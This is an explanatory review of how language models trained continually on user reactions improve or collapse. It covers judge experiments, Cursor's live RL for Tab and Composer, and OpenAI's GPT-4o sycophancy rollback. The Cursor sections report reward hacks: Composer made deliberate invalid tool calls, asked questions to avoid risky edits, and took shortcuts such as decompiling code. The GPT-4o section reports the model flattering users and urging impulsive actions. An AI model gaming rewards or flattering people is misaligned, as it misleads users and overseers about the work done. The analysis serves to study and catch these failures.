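In most earlier experiments, the reward came from a program with access to the right answer, or the model imitated examples that someone had checked. A model that learns from its daily work often has neither, so it needs some other judge of which attempts to learn from. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested several such judges on small agents that trained every night for between two weeks and a year. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the agents learned a shopping task and kept the skill. Agents that judged their own attempts improved for about a week and then lost most of their gains. Judges that relied on users' reactions worked for a few weeks at best.

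The year is simulated, with 30 tasks counting as a "day". A night's training on the shopping task took one to four minutes, and all 127 runs together took about 1,300 hours. The practice tasks ran out after about 227 days, so the longest runs repeated some of them.

### The nightly loop

Most runs used Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters on WebShop, the simulated online shop that Fu and colleagues also used. Each day has four steps:

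1. The agent attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt in words.
2. A judge decides which attempts become lessons. After a rejected attempt, the agent gets one retry with a hint. A successful retry becomes a lesson, and also forms a preference pair with the failed attempt. The true-outcome judge allows no retries.
3. At night, the agent trains a LoRA adapter by SFT on the 150 most recent examples. Each action in a lesson is one example, so this replay store holds about 40 to 50 lessons. The agent also trains on the preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better attempt more probable relative to the worse one.
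4. In the morning, the agent takes an exam of 50 fixed tasks that never appear in practice. The score is the average reward, from 0 to 100, for how well its purchases match the requests.

Training on accepted attempts is a simple form of reinforcement learning. If accepted attempts earn a reward of 1, rejected ones earn 0, and there is no baseline, the rejected attempts contribute nothing to the policy gradient, and the update is SFT on the accepted ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly describes several older self-training methods as fine-tuning weighted by reward. If every update used fresh attempts, this would be 1–0 REINFORCE, which caused little forgetting in *RL's Razor*.

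Kongsilp's loop is less on-policy than that. Each night, the agent makes 10 to 40 updates using attempts collected before the first update, and the replay store adds attempts by older versions of the model. The model makes its successful retries with a hint in the prompt, but the training prompts omit the hint. The preference pairs also use failed attempts as negative examples.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) measured how much fresh sampling can matter. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 67.3% of a set of counting problems before training. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the base model left it at 66.9%, and three rounds of SFT with new samples brought it to 70.1%. GRPO, which sampled new answers for each of its 300 updates, reached 77.8% on the same prompts. Three rounds of sampling closed about 30% of the gap between SFT and GRPO. GRPO also learns from wrong answers,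 so the remaining gap may not be due to stale samples.

### How the judges compared

The true-outcome judge accepts any attempt that earns at least half of the maximum reward. The stated-verdict judge applies a fixed rule to the kind of reaction the simulated user chose, so it never misreads one. In self-judgment, the agent reviews its own steps and purchase, with or without the user's words. The last judge, here called the reader, is a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model whose weights stay frozen during a run. It is given the request and the user's reaction, but not the agent's work. Kongsilp built three versions of it.

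The early experiments used a plain user with one kind of comment for each outcome. The later ones used a more realistic user who might politely give up after a failure, settle for a poor product or move on without a word. These are the average exam scores after two weeks:

| Judge | User | Score on day 14 | True-outcome judge, same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | plain | 14.2 | 63.2 |
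| Self-judgment | plain | 27.0 | 63.2 |
| Self-judgment with the user's words | plain | 23.1 | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | plain | 41.6 | 63.2 |
| First reader | plain | 39.7 | 62.0 |
| Second reader | realistic | 22.5 | 62.0 |
| Third reader | realistic | 45.1 | 62.8 |

Each average covers five runs, or four for self-judgment alone, and some combine very different results. Under the stated verdict, for example, three runs reached 54 to 61 and the other two stayed at 14 to 19.

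The score rose from 13 to 62 because the agent learned the narrow skill of completing a purchase, while its choice of products did not improve. Before training, it bought something on only 19% of exam tasks, and its purchases averaged 67 points. After two weeks with the true-outcome judge, it bought something on 99% of tasks, and its purchases averaged 63 points. When a run collapsed, the agent stopped buying.

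### Why self-judgment decayed

By day 7, the self-judging runs averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. A week later, all nine had fallen below their day-7 scores. Kongsilp let five other self-judging runs with the user's words continue for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to their starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. One run with the true-outcome judge stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 to the end of the year.

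Changing the adapter did not prevent the decline. Kongsilp tried four designs, including one that froze the old adapter every two days and added a new one. All four reached between 46 and 53 on day 7 and fell to between 26 and 38 by day 14.

Models that reward themselves on math problems show a similar rise and fall. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for giving the most common answer among its own attempts. At first the model improved as much as one trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its attempts continued to agree more often, and even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. This reward strengthens whichever answer was already most common, so if the model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, training makes the wrong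 answer almost certain.

Such errors can spread between problems. When He and colleagues trained on 128 problems or fewer, the model stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it collapsed. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces this to a direction of change that the problems share. Removing that direction prevented the collapse, and adding it back made the model collapse again. An agent that gets new tasks every day is closer to the case with many problems.

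Self-judgment can work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a number puzzle, and had them check their own solutions. The checks became less accurate around step 200 as the models learned to exploit them, then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising.

The preference pairs could also explain part of the decline in the shop, because every judge except the true outcome produced retries and pairs. Kongsilp acknowledges this but did not test the true-outcome judge with retries or self-judgment without them.

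### Reading the user's reaction

A frozen reader cannot drift with the agent, but it can misinterpret people's reactions. All three versions could label a reaction unclear, and the agent then learned nothing from it. The first version was trained on about 45,000 reactions, most of them with satisfaction labels from a single dataset. It supplied zero to seven lessons per run in two weeks, while the true-outcome judge supplied 247 to 274. Four of its five runs still finished at 34 to 59, so a few good lessons were enough to teach the agent to buy.

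The second reader learned to match a 32-billion-parameter model's judgments of a wider range of reactions. With the realistic user, two of its runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one of these three, the user asked for loafers and the agent bought nothing. The user thanked the agent warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the attempt the top score.

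The third reader scores a reaction only if it first classifies it as a clear verdict on the result. Kongsilp tested the second and third readers on the same recorded reactions. The second counted 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, while the third counted 1.0%. The third also counted fewer plain acceptances as successes, 59% compared with 70% for the second. Four of the five runs that used the third reader scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the true-outcome judge's 63. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

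### How one bad lesson compounds

Even a reader with a low error rate can do harm when most attempts fail. If the agent buys as rarely in practice as in the first exam, about 24 of its first 30 attempts end without a purchase. The realistic user gives up after roughly half of those, or about 12. At the measured error rates, the second reader would turn about two of these 12 into lessons on the first night, while the third would accept one on the first night in about one run in eight. This rough estimate fits the three collapses under the second reader and the one under the third.

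Until the last WebShop experiment, each action usually counted as a separate training example. A failed attempt often ran to the limit of 15 actions, while a successful purchase took three or four, so one failure could outweigh several successes. Runs with a reader had at most six lessons on the first night, so a single failure could make up most of that night's training. Kongsilp also tried counting each lesson once and training only after five new lessons, but two of the five runs still collapsed.

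After a bad first nightly update, the agent buys even less often. More of its attempts then end with it politely giving up, and hardly any succeed. The replay store keeps the bad training examples until new ones replace them.

### The correlation of −0.81

Kongsilp found that, across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on the final exam. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always came with a lower score.

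The correlation overstates how well the share of lessons that were failures predicts the outcome of a given run. Without the true-outcome runs, the correlation is −0.61. In the self-judging runs, 17% to 47% of lessons were failures and final scores ranged from 0 to 54, but the two were only weakly related. Most of the correlation therefore comes from differences between judges, and the judges also differed in whether they produced preference pairs. Collapse can also raise the share of failures, because a collapsed agent produces little else to learn from.

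The first night gives better evidence, since every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven collapsed. None of the other 13 collapsed, though one never learned anything.

### Clean but scarce lessons

The third reader's four surviving runs also fell, from 53–60 on day 14 to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, about the level of runs under self-judgment. Only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures, but they learned only about two lessons a day. Runs under the true-outcome judge learned 20 or 21 a day and still averaged 62 on day 60.

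Kongsilp does not identify the cause but doubts that a scarcity of lessons alone explains the decline, because the first reader's runs had even fewer lessons and kept their gains to day 14. But the third reader's runs also kept their gains that long, so the earlier experiment was too short to rule scarcity out.

Replay is one possible cause of the decline. A lesson stays in the store for two or three nights at 20 lessons a day but about three weeks at two a day, so the agent trains on it roughly ten times as often at the lower rate. Chen and colleagues found that repeated training on a fixed set of a model's own correct answers caused severe forgetting, and something similar may have happened here. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, which would show whether scarcity is enough to cause the decline.

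### When the customer cannot see the result

The simulated shopper always knew whether a purchase was right. In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the agent changes bookings or orders in a database that the customer cannot see. Kongsilp ran the agents there for 30 days, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the customer. They practised airline and retail tasks, and the exam also included telecom tasks, which they never practised. These are the percentages of tasks completed on day 0 and day 30:

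| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7 billion, third reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| 0.6 billion, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| 0.6 billion, third reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

In 80% of the lessons the reader accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer called the result perfect and the reader scored it 100. The reader had interpreted the customer correctly, but the customer was wrong about the outcome. τ²-bench has no retries, so preference pairs cannot explain the collapse on airline tasks.

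According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training with an unreliable judge improves the model if the judge accepts successes more often than failures, and makes it worse if the reverse is true. When Kongsilp tested the reader on conversations from before any learning, it accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures in retail, but 6% of successes and 30% of failures in airline. At the airline rates, an agent that succeeds 25% of the time would get only about 6% of its lessons from successes. At the retail rates, an agent that succeeds just 11% of the time would get about half of its lessons from successes.

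The condition correctly predicts the airline collapse. It also predicts improvement in retail, which did not happen, possibly because both domains share one adapter. The acceptance rates are also uncertain, because the reader accepted only 34 conversations in that test. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that a lenient checker that still favoured right answers did not make wrong ones more common, which is what the condition predicts. But the condition describes average change over many attempts, so meeting it does not protect an agent whose first night of training contains only one lesson.

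The smaller model's scores hardly changed on the practised domains, and the reason is unclear. Kongsilp attributes this to the model learning from few conversations, but it accepted 2.4 a day, nearly as many as the larger model's 2.6.

The true-outcome runs show that correct lessons can also cause forgetting. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where the agents succeeded most often. Telecom scores fell in all six runs, by an average of 22 points in the larger model and 20 in the smaller one. Changes of less than about 10 points are within the noise, and there was no run without training for comparison.

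### Small models and simulated users

The models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger one might judge its own work better. Size alone does not seem to be enough, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama models that He and colleagues rewarded by majority vote also collapsed. The narrowness of the skill may be a bigger limitation of the WebShop results than model size. An agent can learn to stop buying from one bad lesson, which might do less damage to a skill that depends on many abilities.

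Kongsilp also designed the shopper, including how often it gives up politely. The third reader's labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the give-up that had misled the second reader, so the third reader's success with this shopper is not an independent test. The third reader failed on τ²-bench, where Kongsilp did not design the customer, because the customers were wrong.

Real users may give a model even less to learn from. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), another model assessed the first feedback on each task in two sets of training data, and rated 97.0% of the simulated feedback as fully usable but only 50.4% of the feedback from real conversations. The gap remained large when the kinds of task were matched (96.7% and 54.0%). A strict reader would probably find even fewer clear verdicts in real users' feedback than in simulated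 feedback.

### Turning feedback into text first

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, describes a method that learns from past attempts without accepting or rejecting each one as a whole. The model first writes general notes on the attempts and the feedback. It then trains on its own answers, as in self-distillation fine-tuning, but the teacher, a frozen copy of the model, reads the notes instead of a demonstration. The updated model collects new attempts for the next round.

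They tested the method on two small grid games whose rules the model had to discover. In one, Frozen Lake, the player has to reach a goal without falling into holes. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 7.3% of games at first, 23.8% with its notes in the prompt, and 31.1% after the notes were trained into its weights. It won only 22.7% after training on notes from a 4-billion-parameter model.

To measure retention, Dong and colleagues tested the model on IFEval, which scores instruction following, during two rounds of 20 updates each. The score stayed close to its starting level. When the model instead imitated answers written by the teacher, its score clearly declined and it won fewer games. This result agrees with the earlier evidence for on-policy training, but it comes from one small model and a short run.

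The method still depends on the model's judgment, because the notes can be wrong. In Sokoban, the player has to push a box onto a target, but the published example notes describe the box as an obstacle and the goal as walking to the target. Training on notes still raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 7.5% to 21.4%, so partly wrong notes can help. The games also gave truthful feedback on every move, which polite users do not always give.

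### Limiting where each lesson applies

Li and colleagues address a different error, in which a model applies one user's preference to everyone. Their method, SLIFT, splits each piece of feedback into parts and sorts them by their relation to the original task. A factual correction applies to every valid answer, so it changes the model's default behaviour. A request for a kitchen analogy is an optional refinement, which the model should use only where it fits. The model learns nothing from an unrelated request, such as one for a poem.

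Two LoRA adapters learn the two useful kinds. The first is trained on required corrections, with a KL penalty that keeps it near the original model. The second takes the task and the first adapter's answer as input, and either leaves the answer unchanged or suggests a small change. On every test, it changed fewer than 20% of answers.

Li and colleagues trained two models on 15,000 real interactions and tested whether they still followed instructions (IFEval) and kept their knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro). SDPO, or self-distillation policy optimization, is the method described earlier in which the teacher sees feedback. Each cell gives the IFEval score and then the MMLU-Pro score:

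| Method | Qwen3, 8 billion | Ministral 3, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.6 / 62.3 | 65.9 / 52.3 |
| SFT | 81.8 / 61.7 | 64.7 / 51.6 |
| DPO | 82.0 / 61.9 | 65.0 / 51.8 |
| SDPO | 79.8 / 60.5 | 63.5 / 50.5 |
| SLIFT | 86.4 / 62.2 | 69.7 / 52.2 |

SLIFT improved instruction following and kept nearly all of the MMLU-Pro score, but the other methods did not forget much either. SLIFT's second adapter made no changes on MMLU-Pro, so that score reflects only the first. Teaching the second adapter when to leave an answer unchanged mattered most for instruction following. When the researchers removed the training examples that teach this, the IFEval score fell from 86.4 to 72.2 for Qwen and from 69.7 to 57.6 for Ministral.

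In a separate test with simulated users, Qwen's average score on new tasks rose from 49.2 to 53.1 after one round of training and to 54.9 after a second. The test did not measure retention, and two rounds are too few to show a decline like the one in the shop. That decline began after about a week of nightly updates under self-judgment and after two weeks under the third reader.

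## Two products trained on their users' reactions

Kongsilp simulated both the users and the passing days, but two companies have trained commercial models on the reactions of real people. Cursor, which makes a code editor, released new versions of its coding agent as often as every five hours, each trained on programmers' reactions to the one before. It twice had to correct the reward because the agent had learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. It withdrew the resulting update in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Neither company reported that its model had lost a skill. The changes were in everyday behaviour, and how soon anyone noticed them depended largely on what the company was measuring.

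### A reward for accepted suggestions

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* in September 2025. They explain the reward with an example in which Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

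0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted therefore earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. The reward used in the product also depended on the size of the suggestion and on whether it led to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The new model mainly left out suggestions that users would have rejected.

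### The five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trained it on live use:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards.
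3. It calculates an update to all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant regressions, it releases the checkpoint and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which allows four or five releases a day. Tab's cycle took one and a half to two hours.

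Speed matters because a policy gradient update is only correct for outputs sampled from the model being updated. After one update, the old sessions come from a slightly different model than the current one, and the mismatch grows with each further update on the same data. Cursor keeps its data fully or almost fully on-policy by releasing each new checkpoint and collecting fresh reactions to it. Jackson and colleagues expect that training on older data would make the model more likely to overdo a behaviour after it has stopped helping.

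Live training also has drawbacks that simulated training does not. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure, described the main ones in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A simulated task allows 16 or 128 attempts, but a real user's request produces only one, so GRPO has no group to compare. The signal is noisier, each update needs a large batch, and the GPUs sit idle while the data comes in. The model also has to be good before live training begins, because people would abandon a bad one and provide no feedback. Cursor therefore trained Composer to reason and use tools in simulated sessions first.

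Cassano expected the cycle to become longer again. Users currently react to most edits within an hour, but an agent that works alone for several hours gets its feedback much later.

Cursor has not published the reward. Cassano said only that it is based on signs that a user was happy or sad about an output. In a separate account of how it measures quality, Cursor says it tracks the fraction of an agent's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's replies. If the user moves on to the next feature, Cursor counts that as a strong sign of success, and if the user pastes in an error trace, it counts that as a sign of failure. These signals are more concrete than politeness, which misled some of the judges in Kongsilp's experiments, but they can also mislead, because a user can keep bad code without noticing that it is bad.

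### What the A/B test showed

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Live training changed three measures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or number of updates between the versions, and do not say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. Effects this small are hard to detect without heavy traffic. If 70% of edits normally stayed and the true relative improvement was 2.28%, each group would need about 13,000 edits for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A popular product could easily collect that many edits, which would be impractical for a small laboratory.

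The first two measures are also close to what the training probably rewarded, so they are good evidence that live training improved performance on its own target, at least slightly. They do not measure abilities that seldom affect whether users keep an edit or complain.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

In the first reward hack, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded every example containing an invalid call, such as a badly formed request to read a file, so these failures never counted against Composer.

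Discarding examples of a behaviour can make it more common, even though the behaviour earns no reward. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a genuine attempt 98% of the time and a broken call 2% of the time, and the broken calls are discarded. Training lowers the probability of genuine attempts that fail. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, the broken call becomes more likely. Cursor corrected this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company discovered the problem.

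The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour, because Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Because of a quirk in the reward, which Cursor has not described, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall while monitoring the editing rate and changed the reward to stabilise it.

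A hypothetical example shows why the share of edits that users keep would not have revealed the problem. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 60 are easy and users keep 90% of the edits, while 40 are risky and users keep half. If Composer makes an edit for every request, users keep 74 out of 100. If it asks a question instead on half of the risky requests, they keep 64 out of 80. The share rises from 74% to 80% even though Composer has made fewer useful edits. The published A/B results do not include how often Composer made an edit, so they cannot rule out that some of the improvement came from Composer avoiding risky edits.

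Neither hack involved forgetting in the usual sense. Composer could presumably still write the edits it was avoiding, and no new task had overwritten an old one. The reward favoured the change, so replaying old examples or penalising KL divergence would probably have slowed the drift without removing its cause. The timing of a correction still matters, because if Composer had almost stopped making edits on risky requests, it would have produced few for a corrected reward to reinforce.

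Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking both more likely and easier to expose. The model could exploit any part of the system that collects and scores reactions, but real users complain when their work isn't done. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but both hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Complaints also help only with faults that users notice and dislike.

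### What Cursor tests and what it has published

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes several tests of behaviour in addition to CursorBench. They cover ambiguous requests, instruction following, code quality, interruptions by the user, and "eager editing", which means changing code when the user has only asked a question. The eager editing test would not have caught the drift towards asking questions, since a model that rarely edits would do well on it. A company that tests for one error therefore also needs to watch for the opposite error.

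Cursor also found unwanted habits during simulated training. Composer 2 began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal, and the researchers added rewards to correct such behaviour. The next version, Composer 2.5, trained on tasks that required it to rebuild a feature deleted from a codebase. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and once decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Automated monitoring agents helped Cursor find these shortcuts.

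The published results on learning are encouraging. CursorBench scores rose from 38.0% for Composer 1 to 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 61.3% for Composer 2. During Composer 2's simulated training, both its average score and its best score over several attempts improved. This differs from the narrowing that Nguyen, La and colleagues found in mathematics.

These results show little about stability, however. The technical report gives scores only for coding benchmarks, and losses elsewhere may not concern the company. Cassano compared a model to a storage drive and said that Cursor wants to use all of the model's capacity for software engineering inside its own editor. Under that aim, a model could acceptably forget how to write a poem, but not how to use a rare programming language. Cursor has not published long-run results for older skills, in coding or outside it, or reported how often a new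 checkpoint fails its tests.

Such frequent releases make small losses a particular risk. At nearly five updates a day, a model that lost 0.1 points on some skill with each update would lose about 14 points in a month, but no single comparison with the previous checkpoint would detect the loss. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older one would reveal it. Cursor may do this internally, but it has not reported doing so.

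The chain of live updates is also shorter than one might assume from the product names. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, so Composer 2.5 did not simply continue from Composer 2's weights. The two releases were about two months apart, long enough for roughly 290 five-hour cycles if the cycles ran without pause. Starting again from the open model would discard any damage that had built up in Composer 2's weights, along with whatever it had learned from users, unless Cursor transferred that learning through data.

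Composer 2.5's training also included a form of self-distillation. When the model made a mistake, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor gave the teacher a hint and corrected the student only at that step. This directly targets the mistake, which would barely affect a single reward for a long session.

Later announcements still do not report how well the models retain older skills. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, describes a broader model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, and says that Composer 2.5 would remain available. It also says that an old snapshot of Cursor's code was accidentally included in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench. Such contamination affects measurements of stability as well as rankings, because a model that has memorised part of a regression test can pass it after losing the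 underlying skill. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a longer reinforcement learning run but gives no results for live training or for the retention of older skills. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### An open system that learns from conversation

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open framework that researchers outside Cursor can use to study this kind of training. The framework collects whatever follows each of an agent's actions, such as a user's reply or an error message. A judge model rates the action as good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, the judge also turns the correction into a hint for self-distillation.

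The framework was tested on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Training counted as successful once the model satisfied a user's preference in its first reply in three consecutive sessions. When all three users shared one model, combining GRPO rewards with hints took an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.1 for the rewards alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Two systems that stored memories without changing the weights took 14.5 and 14.9. When each user had a separate model, the combined method lost its advantage over the memory systems, needing 15.0 sessions to their 15.1.

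Wang and colleagues also address stability, but they are mainly concerned with keeping training from breaking down. A hint can greatly change the probability of some tokens, so they limit the size of each correction. In one experiment with tools, answers kept getting longer during training. Half of them ended up cut off at the length limit without this control, compared with a fifth with it. In the tests with simulated users, they stopped once the model had learned the preference, and did not check whether it lasted or what it displaced. The measure of friendliness was also easy to satisfy, because it was based on phrases such as "well done!", which an agent can write whether or not the homework is good.

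### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a similar problem with real users, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company released an update to GPT-4o over two days, 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI regarded this as a possible safety problem because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days before the fuller account.

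This case may not strictly be continual reinforcement learning, because OpenAI does not specify whether the April version started from the previous version's weights. It describes its general method as taking a pretrained model, applying SFT and then running reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The case is therefore stronger evidence about how changing the reward can remove a behaviour that users of an earlier version relied on than about what happens to weights over many rounds of training.

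The rewards reflected whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they were in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI had tested many of its adjustments separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial.

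OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone removing the restraint. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while each of two new signals gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average:

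| Signals in the reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One new signal, with 20% of the weight | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Both new signals, with 20% each | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Either new signal could pass a test on its own, because the candid answer would still score higher. When both are added, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and training begins to favor flattery.

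Even such a small difference can have a large effect under some algorithms. If half the attempts in a GRPO group earn 0.64 and half earn 0.66, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if half had been wrong and half right. *Composer 2 Technical Report* leaves out the division because it greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when all the attempts are equally correct. OpenAI has not disclosed which algorithm it used for GPT-4o, so this effect may not have contributed to the sycophancy.

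### Why the tests passed

OpenAI's offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had research projects on related subjects such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they guarded against a loss of refusals but not a loss of candour.

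The A/B test gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to the reward. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether its answers are better or just more flattering. The other measures, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, have a similar weakness, because people can prefer flattering answers and come back for more. OpenAI acknowledged that the test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

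Expert testers came closest to finding the problem. They talk to each new model before release and judge whether it feels helpful and respectful. Some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed vague doubts from a few experts against positive results from its tests and users, and released the update. It later called that the wrong decision.

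### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI could establish from its own records that it had added a reward, that the tests were favourable but none measured sycophancy, that testers had doubts, and that it decided to release the update. The company is less certain about what caused the sycophancy. It first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that GPT-4o became overly supportive "as a result". But in its second statement it called its explanation an early assessment, saying that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

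To separate these causes, OpenAI would need to train versions of the model that each left out one change, then measure sycophancy in all of them. It has not published such an experiment. The thumbs-up explanation is plausible, because people often approve of answers that agree with them, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the effect came from that reward. If the changes interacted, as suspected, removing any one of them might have prevented the problem, in which case there would be no single cause.

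### Finding a fault and reversing it

OpenAI took longer to recognise the problem than to apply a first correction. It monitored early use for two days after the full release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

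| | Composer | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between updates | About five hours | Five major updates in about a year |
| User signals the company tracked | Edits kept, dissatisfied replies | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use |
| What revealed the fault | Monitoring of the editing rate, for the second hack | User feedback and internal signals after release |
| Correction | Changed the reward and kept training | Changed the system prompt, then restored the old model |
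| Time to correct | Not published | About three days to the first correction, five to full reversal |

Cursor can prepare and release a new checkpoint in about five hours, but correcting a fault can take longer, because someone first has to notice it and trace it to the reward, and the model may then need several updates to unlearn the behaviour. Restoring an old checkpoint would be faster, but it would discard everything useful the model had learned since. If Cursor took three days to notice a problem, as OpenAI did, it could release about 14 more updates in the meantime. Frequent updates therefore speed up corrections only if monitoring is at least as frequent.

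The two products also differ in how easily users can judge the result. A programmer can run the code and see that it fails, but someone who asks whether to leave a job or stop speaking to a relative may not learn for months whether the advice was good, and may rate a harmful answer highly. OpenAI therefore proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, though that signal arrives too late to be used in a five-hour cycle.

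### Behaviour without its own test

Both companies required new versions to pass tests before general release. Such tests can protect a behaviour only if at least one measurement falls when the behaviour gets worse. Otherwise, training can raise the reward by making the behaviour worse, and the result can look like progress. Cursor measured Composer's editing rate, so it could see the rate fall. OpenAI did not measure GPT-4o's candour, and the measures it did have improved as candour declined.

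In response, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release procedure. It also committed to treating problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measurement or experts' judgement. It planned to give more weight to interactive testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests should catch the same fault if it returns, but giving more weight to experts' judgement matters more for faults that nobody has yet thought to test.

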